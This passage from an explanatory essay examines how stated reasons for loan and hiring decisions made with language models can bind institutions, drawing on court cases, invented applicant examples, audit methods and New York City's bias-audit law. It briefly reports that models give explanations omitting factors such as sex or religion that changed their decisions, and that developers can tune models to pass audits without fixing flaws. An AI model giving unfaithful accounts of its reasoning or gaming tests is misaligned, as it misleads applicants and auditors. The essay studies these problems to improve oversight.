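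The Court had already concluded that Ross had the power to ask the question and that the evidence before him could support asking it. It also accepted that officials may have unstated motives alongside the stated one. Ross lost because his only stated reason did not match the records. The Court normally avoids examining officials' thoughts, but it found enough evidence in their emails to reject that reason. The administration soon gave up on the question.

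### When a model supplies the reason

Of these three cases, only *Reeves* applies to private employers, and American courts disagree about whether to use the same method for lending. A refused loan applicant can't simply cite *Chenery* against her bank. The cases are more useful as a guide to what a stated reason needs before it can bind anyone: a person or organisation that must answer for it, a record from the time of the decision, and some consequence for departing from it.

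The first of these is the easiest to supply, because a deployer can be held responsible for text that no human wrote. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. He flew, applied, and learned that the airline's policy did not allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words and ordered the airline to pay. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned misleading information given to a customer, which is a simpler matter than the reason given for refusing a customer. But its reasoning applies fairly well to someone who pays off a loan because of a letter from her bank.

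Keeping an adequate record is harder. American lenders generally have to keep credit applications and notices for 25 months, so the letter should survive. But if the bank asks its language model for a reason only after the applicant complains, the model generates a new text from the application and the refusal. The Supreme Court refused to consider this kind of late justification in *Chenery*. To show what it relied on, the bank would need to save the model's version, instructions, input and output when it made the decision. These records would prove what the stated reason was, but that reason might still not be the true cause of the decision.

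The biggest problem may be that the inference in *Reeves* assumes employers know why they made a decision. The Court observed that the employer is in the best position to give the actual reason. If it gives a false one, a jury may reasonably suspect that it has something to hide. But an employer that uses a language model may not know the actual reason. Models give false explanations for all sorts of decisions, so an innocent employer and a discriminating one could send out letters that are wrong equally often. Proof that a letter is false would then be much weaker evidence of discrimination.

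Many federal appeals courts already ask whether the employer honestly believed its stated reason, even if the reason was mistaken. A recruiter could truthfully say that she believed what the model wrote, so a candidate who disproved the reason would gain very little. Arcuschin and colleagues found that religion and sex seldom appear in the models' reasoning when they change a decision, so the recruiter's honest belief might help to hide their effect.

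Courts could prevent this by refusing to accept a model's self-explanation as the employer's reason without other evidence that it is true. An employer that offers no reason in response to a basic case of discrimination generally loses. If its recruiter can say only that the model gave a particular explanation, a court could treat the employer as having offered no reason. Employers would then have a strong incentive to use systems they can explain. The rule would be hard on an employer whose model had made a fair decision, but the employer, unlike the candidate, chose the model.

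### Two applicants with the same file

Suppose Ruth and Marta have identical finances and apply for loans at a bank that uses a language model to decide applications. The model refuses both. Ruth's letter says that her repayments are too high for her income, and Marta's says that she missed a payment. The bank has approved two similar customers, Ines and Carol.

| | Monthly income | Monthly repayments | Missed payments | Decision | Stated reason |
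|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | $2,800 | $600 | 1 | Refused | Repayments too high |
| Marta | $2,800 | $600 | 1 | Refused | Missed payment |
| Ines | $2,800 | $600 | 0 | Approved | None |
| Carol | $2,800 | $400 | 1 | Approved | None |

The two letters could both be true, even though they look inconsistent. Ruth's letter commits the bank to refusing other people with her income and repayments, and it did refuse Marta. But the bank approved Ines, who has the same repayments as Ruth, and Carol, who has a missed payment like Marta's. If either problem were enough for a refusal, the bank should have refused the other applicant who had it.

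The bank might answer that it refuses people only when they have both problems. That policy is sensible, and the scorecard from the first example would have produced the same four decisions. But neither letter states the policy, so whether the bank may now rely on this answer depends on what binds the bank.

Ruth's letter can bind the bank only if it counts as the bank's own statement, either because someone with authority approved it or because the law treats it that way. The bank must also have recorded the reason before the dispute began, and a rule like the one in *Chenery* must prevent it from defending the refusal with a fact it knew about and left out. The bank could not then bring up Ruth's missed payment. It would have to explain why her repayments were too high when the same repayments were acceptable for Ines, or decide again. Marta could make the equivalent argument by pointing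 to Carol.

Since their files are identical, each woman could also use the other's letter. If the bank refused Ruth because of her repayments, Marta can ask why nobody mentioned hers. If both letters bound the bank, it would have committed itself to treating either problem as enough for refusal, and its approvals of Ines and Carol would both contradict that commitment. It would have to correct the letters or reconsider some of the decisions.

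Even this would not guarantee Ruth a loan, because a commitment to refuse people with high repayments is not a promise to approve everyone else. If she reduces her repayments to $400 and applies again, her finances will match Carol's, and the bank's treatment of Carol will give her a better argument than her own letter does. For the letter to be a promise, it would have to say that the bank will approve her at $400 if nothing else changes, and how long the offer lasts. Marta has no reason to reduce her debts, so she may wait two years for the missed payment to drop off her record, although she could have had the loan as soon as Ruth.

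The bank could avoid most of this by deciding on its reasons before the model processes any applications. Managers could approve a list of grounds with definite limits, such as "repayments above a fifth of income together with a missed payment in the past two years", and require every refusal to rest on one of them. Ordinary software could check whether the ground applies to the file, which would leave less for the language model to do. The letters to Ruth and Marta would then match, and both would cite a policy that managers had approved.

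Without such a policy, Ruth and Marta would have to discover the problem themselves. Even if they were friends and compared their letters, they would still know nothing about Ines and Carol, whose files only the bank can see.

### Rights that few people can use

The need for comparison supports an objection in Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale's *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). They warned that a right to explanation could create a "transparency fallacy", much as privacy notices gave people the illusion of control over their data. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use such a right, so the law would leave the work of controlling powerful systems to the individuals least able to do it. Edwards and Veale saw more promise in duties for organisations, such as assessing a system's impact and designing it to protect people from the start, and in outside certification.

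The court cases do little to refute them. Reeves had to take his employer to trial and then, even after a jury found its stated reason false, to the Supreme Court. The managers in *Chenery* had valuable shares at stake and could pay lawyers for years of argument. A woman who wants to borrow a few thousand dollars will probably try another bank rather than sue.

However, one person can sometimes use a stated reason on behalf of many. A union or an ombudsman can collect letters from people who would never sue, and a successful claim may make a deployer change how it treats everybody, including those who threw their letters away. This requires an organisation with the money and legal power to compare cases, and a law that gives people letters without creating such an organisation does not answer Edwards and Veale's objection. But the duties they prefer would not expose a mistake in one applicant's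 file.

### Reasons that cost nothing to write

Another objection is that language models have made reasons so easy to produce that they mean little. A model can justify refusing an applicant in seconds, and could usually justify approving the same person just as fluently. If the bank dislikes the first letter, it can generate ten more and send the one least likely to cause trouble.

Using a language model to write reasons weakens one of the traditional arguments for requiring them, that writing reasons makes people think. It also makes a contrived reason harder to expose. Ross's staff spent months looking for a justification and left emails that the court could read. With a language model, one employee could have listed possible justifications in a morning, and the only evidence might have been the employee's prompts, if the department had kept them.

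A stated reason can bind an institution even if it took no effort to write. A signature takes a second, and people can lose their houses over one. If a bank must reconsider its decision whenever the reasons in its letter conflict with how it treats similar people, it has an incentive to check every letter, even one that took no effort to write. Language models could also help applicants by drafting their complaints.

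Generated letters may also commit the bank to less. A model can fit each letter closely to one customer's file: "Given your recent change of employer, the timing of your missed payment and your current repayments, we were unable to approve your application." This seems more considerate than "repayments above a fifth of income", but perhaps no other customer has the same combination of circumstances, so the bank will never have to treat a second case the same way. More personal letters may therefore make it harder to catch the bank contradicting its stated reasons.

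### Signing someone else's text

A bank may say that none of this matters because an officer reads every letter and adopts it as his own. Courts have faced a similar question, because busy judges sometimes ask the winning side's lawyers to draft the judges' findings. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), a judge decided that a city had rejected a woman for a job because of her sex, briefly set out his conclusions, and asked her lawyer to write the detailed findings. The Supreme Court criticised judges who copy such drafts word for word, but held that findings a judge adopts are still the judge's own.

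By that standard, an officer's signature should be enough to make the bank answer for the letter, and the bank could not avoid responsibility by blaming the model. But the signature does not show that the officer exercised any judgement. The judge in *Anderson* heard the witnesses and made up his mind before he asked for a draft, and he let the city respond to it. An officer who sees the model's refusal and reasons before he opens the file has done none of this, and the experiments on reliance suggest that he may then be less likely to notice a mistake.

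Asking the officer whether the reasons are really his would not show whether they are, because he could sincerely defend a letter the model wrote. People in the choice blindness experiment sincerely defended photographs they had not chosen. The bank would have better evidence if the officer had to write a line or two about the file before he saw the model's text. If his note mentions only the missed payment and the letter mentions only the repayments, the bank has to find out which was the reason before it sends anything to the applicant.

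## Can auditors check stated reasons, and can audits replace them?

Ruth and Marta had only their letters to compare, but an auditor may be able to see the bank's files and run its model. She can then change the fact a letter gives as the reason, rerun the application, and see whether the bank would still have refused it.

### A thousand refusals for low income

Suppose a lender gave low income as the only reason for 1,000 refusals (the figures are invented). An auditor first has to turn that reason into a testable claim, such as that the lender would have approved each applicant at $4,000 a month with nothing else changed. She then reruns every application through the lender's system with that income. When the system still refuses, she changes the applicant's other weak point, such as heavy debts, first on its own and then together with the income.

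| Change that reverses the refusal | Refusals | Verdict on the stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income alone | 620 | Income was decisive |
| Both changes together, but neither alone | 300 | True but incomplete |
| The other change alone, but not higher income | 80 | Wrong, because income was not needed for the refusal |

In the 620 cases, a higher income would have got the applicant the loan, although the lender may have chosen that reason from several true ones.

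The 300 applicants had two problems, each enough for a refusal, so higher pay alone would not have got them a loan. The 80 would have got the loan on their existing incomes if their debts had been lower, so their letters gave a reason that made no difference to the decision. Regulation B requires a lender to give its principal reasons, so those 80 letters would almost certainly break it. The 300 letters might break it too, because each left out a problem that was enough for a refusal.

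The auditor doesn't have to test every letter a lender sends. If these 1,000 were a random sample of 50,000, she could estimate with 95% confidence that between 6% and 10% of the 50,000 gave the wrong reason, affecting roughly 3,000 to 5,000 people.

Her results depend on the $4,000. With a smaller increase, fewer refusals would flip and the letters would look less accurate, so she should set the figure before she starts. If a letter stated the lender's own threshold, she wouldn't have to choose a figure. She must also keep each altered application consistent. If the lender's system uses a debt-to-income ratio, she must recalculate it, and a language model might respond oddly to a part-time cashier who earns $20,000 a month. Finding the other weak point can take a lot of work, since an application with twenty features has 190 pairs of them.

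Arcuschin and colleagues, and Arunkumar V, ran tests like this on language models, but they used invented applications and models they could query freely. An auditor of a real lender's old letters needs much more from the lender.

### What the lender has to keep

The auditor needs to run the whole decision system, including the cut-off and any business rules around the model. If a blacklist caused a refusal, running the model alone will not reproduce it. She also needs the version in use on the day of the decision. The lender may have retrained its model since then, or, if it rents a language model, the supplier may have withdrawn the old version.

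The auditor needs the inputs exactly as the system received them, because today's credit report may no longer show the missed payment that counted against the applicant in March. She also needs a copy of the letter, saved when the lender sent it, and the instructions that produced it. The model's written reasoning is worth saving too, but only as a guide to what to test, because models often leave out things that changed their decisions.

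If the system's outputs vary, one rerun proves little. Suppose a language model refuses the same application in 14 out of 20 runs. If an auditor raises the income and a single run produces an approval, she can't conclude that income was decisive, because the unchanged application would have been approved 30% of the time anyway. She has to run both versions repeatedly. If the higher income cuts refusals from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20, she can report that income mattered a great deal, but not that it decided this particular refusal.

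Existing and proposed recordkeeping rules would preserve only some of this. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes draft Illinois rules that would make employers keep their notices and related records of AI use for four years. New York City proposed a rule in October 2026 that requires three years of logs, but it covers customer-service chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, once the postponed sections apply. CK waited more than five years for her judgment from the Court of Justice, and a deployer that kept logs only for the minimum period would have had nothing left to rerun by then.

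### Checking from outside

Applicants might hope to do without an auditor by pooling their letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how far this can succeed when outsiders see only decisions and the explanations that came with them. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should match the model for people similar to the applicant. Its error, which they call the local loss, is the share of those similar people for whom the rule and the model give different answers:

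local loss = probability that the rule and the model disagree about a person, given that the person is in the region the explanation covers

An auditor sets the largest acceptable local loss and estimates how many explanations exceed it. This requires decisions about several people in the same region, which may be tiny. Suppose an explanation covers only the tenth of applicants closest to the applicant who received it on each feature, and the features are unrelated. With three features, one applicant in 1,000 is similar enough to help check the explanation. With ten features, it is one in ten billion, and there are fewer than ten billion people alive.

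Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users who have only decisions and explanations are "never in the position to audit explanations" in the typical high-dimensional setting. They want a third party with more access to the model to do the auditing. Their proof does not cover Shapley values, which don't define a region in this way, and it does not make every pooled letter useless. "We refuse everyone whose repayments exceed a fifth of income and who has missed a payment" covers many people, and one approved borrower with both problems would disprove it. Outsiders can therefore most easily check the broad reasons, which are also the ones that commit a bank most.

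Explanations may greatly help an auditor who can put questions to the system. *XAudit* (Yadav, 2022) studies auditors who want to know whether a feature affects a model's decisions and who receive an explanation with each answer. It finds counterfactuals "extremely helpful", though it analyses only linear models and decision trees. The scorecard shows why they help. The woman is 4 points short of a loan. If distance is measured in a straight line, with money in hundreds of dollars, the nearest passing application has about $28 more income, $41 less in repayments and 0.55 fewer missed payments. All three figures change, so an auditor can see from this one explanation that all three affect the decision.

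This is absurd as advice, since nobody can remove half a missed payment. But the three changes are in the ratio 2 to 3 to 4, the same as the scorecard's points for income, repayments and missed payments, so the auditor has learned the relative importance of every feature from a single answer. If the form had included sex and the change for it had been zero, she would know that the scorecard didn't use it. However, she has to trust that the bank sent the nearest passing application. She can run the application to confirm that it passes, but she needs more queries to check that no nearer one does.

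### When outputs are not enough

The test on the 1,000 refusals requires black-box access, which lets the auditor choose inputs and see outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by Cen and Alur (2024), treats this as the minimum an auditor should have. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that it is often too little. They want auditors to have white-box access, which lets them examine a model's weights and internal calculations and train it further. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to the model's code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

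They argue that a modern AI system accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, so an auditor finds only the problems she thinks to look for. With black-box access, she also cannot tell which part of a system caused a result. For example, if a filter is catching a language model's worst outputs, she will not know what happens when the filter fails. A developer that knows what is in the tests can also adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

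Examining a model's internals can provide evidence that queries can't. Suppose an auditor wants to show that a lender's language model does not use an applicant's sex. She can swap "he" and "she" in thousands of applications and find no difference, but a subtler clue, such as membership of a women's football team, might still affect the outcome. If she trains a second program to guess the applicant's sex from the model's internal numbers, and that program does no better than chance, she has stronger evidence. Casper and colleagues make this argument using the example of whether a chatbot panders to users' politics, though they acknowledge that the tools for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect.

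They are also sceptical of explanations based only on queries, because many such methods don't reliably identify which inputs caused an output. This is a fair objection to feature attributions, but it applies less to the test on the 1,000 refusals. If the auditor has the right version and the system always gives the same output for the same input, a rerun at $4,000 shows exactly what the lender would have decided at that income. It doesn't show how the model treats income in general, or whether the lender uses the same system when nobody is checking.

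Companies resist deeper access because they fear leaks. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. They suggest letting auditors run their tools on the company's servers without being able to copy the model, or work in a secure room at the company's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities, which need at least as much protection as a consumer lender's scorecard, and financial auditors see confidential accounts under rules on secrecy and conflicts of interest.

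### Proof that the bank kept to its rule

Cryptography offers another answer to secrecy. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll and colleagues (2016) want computer systems to guarantee "procedural regularity", meaning that an institution announces a rule in advance and applies it consistently. Their methods let the institution prove this while keeping parts of the rule secret. Secrecy can be legitimate, for example when full disclosure would expose private data or help tax cheats avoid an audit.

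Before making any decisions, the bank puts its rule through a mathematical function that produces a short code, and publishes the code. The code doesn't reveal the rule, but if the bank later substitutes another rule, the code won't match. With each decision, the bank supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone confirm, without seeing the rule, that the rule behind the published code gives the applicant's result when applied to her data. If the rule involves chance, the bank must also commit to its random numbers.

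The auditor would then know that the bank had used the same rule for Ruth, Marta, Ines and Carol, which would help a lot in disputes about which version was in force. The method works best for compact rules such as scorecards, because producing such a proof for a large language model takes far more computing than running the model. But a bank can apply a bad rule consistently. The Finnish scoring system that gave men fewer points than women could have passed this check, and so could a decision based on a stranger's missed payment. Kroll and colleagues see procedural regularity as a foundation for investigating discrimination and other breaches of law, and their longer 2017 article describes ways to build protection against some kinds of discrimination into a system.

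### Judging a system by its results

If an auditor can test a system this thoroughly, a regulator might decide that stated reasons are unnecessary. Norvig's and Hinton's doubts about explanations point towards this proposal. The regulator would approve a lender's system only after it had passed tests on past applications, limit its error rate and the differences between groups, and keep measuring both once the system was in use. Niskanen Center's *Whither Algorithmic Accountability* points out that nobody needs to understand a neural network to verify its outcomes, because people can observe them. But it doesn't propose dropping explanations, and says highly consequential decisions probably need as much explainability as possible.

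Testing a system's results can reveal problems that accurate letters don't. Suppose a lender requires an income of $3,000 a month from men and $3,300 from women. A woman who earns $3,100 gets a letter that cites low income, and the letter passes the auditor's test because the lender would have approved her at $4,000. An auditor who compared approval rates for men and women with similar finances would find the difference. Testing a system before use can also stop an error from reaching anyone. If the Australian government had checked its averaging method against what people actually earned in the weeks when they claimed benefits, it could have found the mistake before sending any debt notices.

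However, results are harder to measure than they seem. A lender can count how many of its borrowers default, but it can't learn how many of the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to some of the applicants its system rejects. Casper and colleagues note that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. Somebody also has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

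Averages also can't show whose file contains a stranger's missed payment, and an auditor who reran the decision wouldn't find the mistake either. The auditor would use the file as the lender stored it, find that removing the missed payment reverses the refusal, and confirm that the lender's stated reason was correct. The applicant still needs her letter to catch this kind of mistake.

### New York City's bias audits

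New York City has tried to regulate hiring tools by measuring their results. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools' results every year for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool.

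The main figure is the impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

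In Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), a few months after the law took effect, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The search yielded 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

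The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets this test. Two companies can therefore use the same software and have different obligations to candidates, and outsiders can't tell whether a company without a report is breaking the law or exempt from it. *Null Compliance* calls this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

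The published results looked reassuring, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for audits and then decided not to publish them, and that many tools on the market fall short of the rule. Publishing a poor ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, so an employer's lawyers may consider it riskier than not publishing.

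The audits also leave people out. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports by November 2024, and found that missing demographic data could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule. In a hypothetical case, a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. It also advances 8 of another 40 women, who left the question about sex blank. Counting them would lower the women's rate to 50 in 140 and the ratio to 0.71. The researchers also found that some employers or auditors had replaced old reports with new ones, erasing the record of earlier results.

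### Who checks the audits?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and the New York State Comptroller reviewed that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these involved issues such as the auditors' independence, the data they used and how the companies posted the results. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published something, so the comparison could not show how many other employers should have published but had not.

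The department mostly waited for complaints, but complaining was difficult. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Rejected candidates also had little reason to call, because they probably didn't know that a tool had assessed them. In 2024, the department told Columbia News Service that it had received no complaints about the law (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*).

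The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and more thorough reviews of audits. It refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence that employers were widely breaking the law. Since employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, the department is unlikely to get such evidence without looking for it. *Null Compliance* had described the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that the department had this power and rarely used it.

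Audits can therefore become theatre much as letters can. An employer could publish a terrible ratio and keep using the software. The city's guidance confirms that employers need not act on the results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Yet when the law took effect, news outlets described it as making companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist", as Gerchick and colleagues recall. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who covers hiring software, told Columbia News Service: "It looks like we're regulating AI, when, in reality, so few companies comply." Candidates could rarely find the reports, and none of those in *Null Compliance* explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

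The published audits still did some good. Researchers and the Comptroller could find their flaws only because employers had to post them. One employer told the researchers that it had decided against using its tools for jobs in New York City because of the law. The figures may also help people who sue. In December 2025 New York State wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. This makes a low ratio more useful to a claimant and gives employers another reason not to publish one.

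Most of these weaknesses come from choices in the law. A legislature could set a minimum ratio, require every employer that uses such software to register it, and keep all the audits in one public archive. Gerchick and colleagues recommend central archives and standard formats. A legislature could also specify what auditors may inspect. Cen and Alur note that Local Law 144 leaves this open. Connecticut's new law on employment tools, which takes effect in October 2027, instead requires notices without bias audits, and Colorado dropped its general duty to assess impact.

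New York City may enforce its law more actively. In September 2026 the department announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help it build cases, WilmerHale reports. With access to employers' systems and records, the division could rerun rejected applications, as the auditor did with the 1,000 refusals. But Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to tell candidates why they rejected them, so the division would often have no stated reasons to test.
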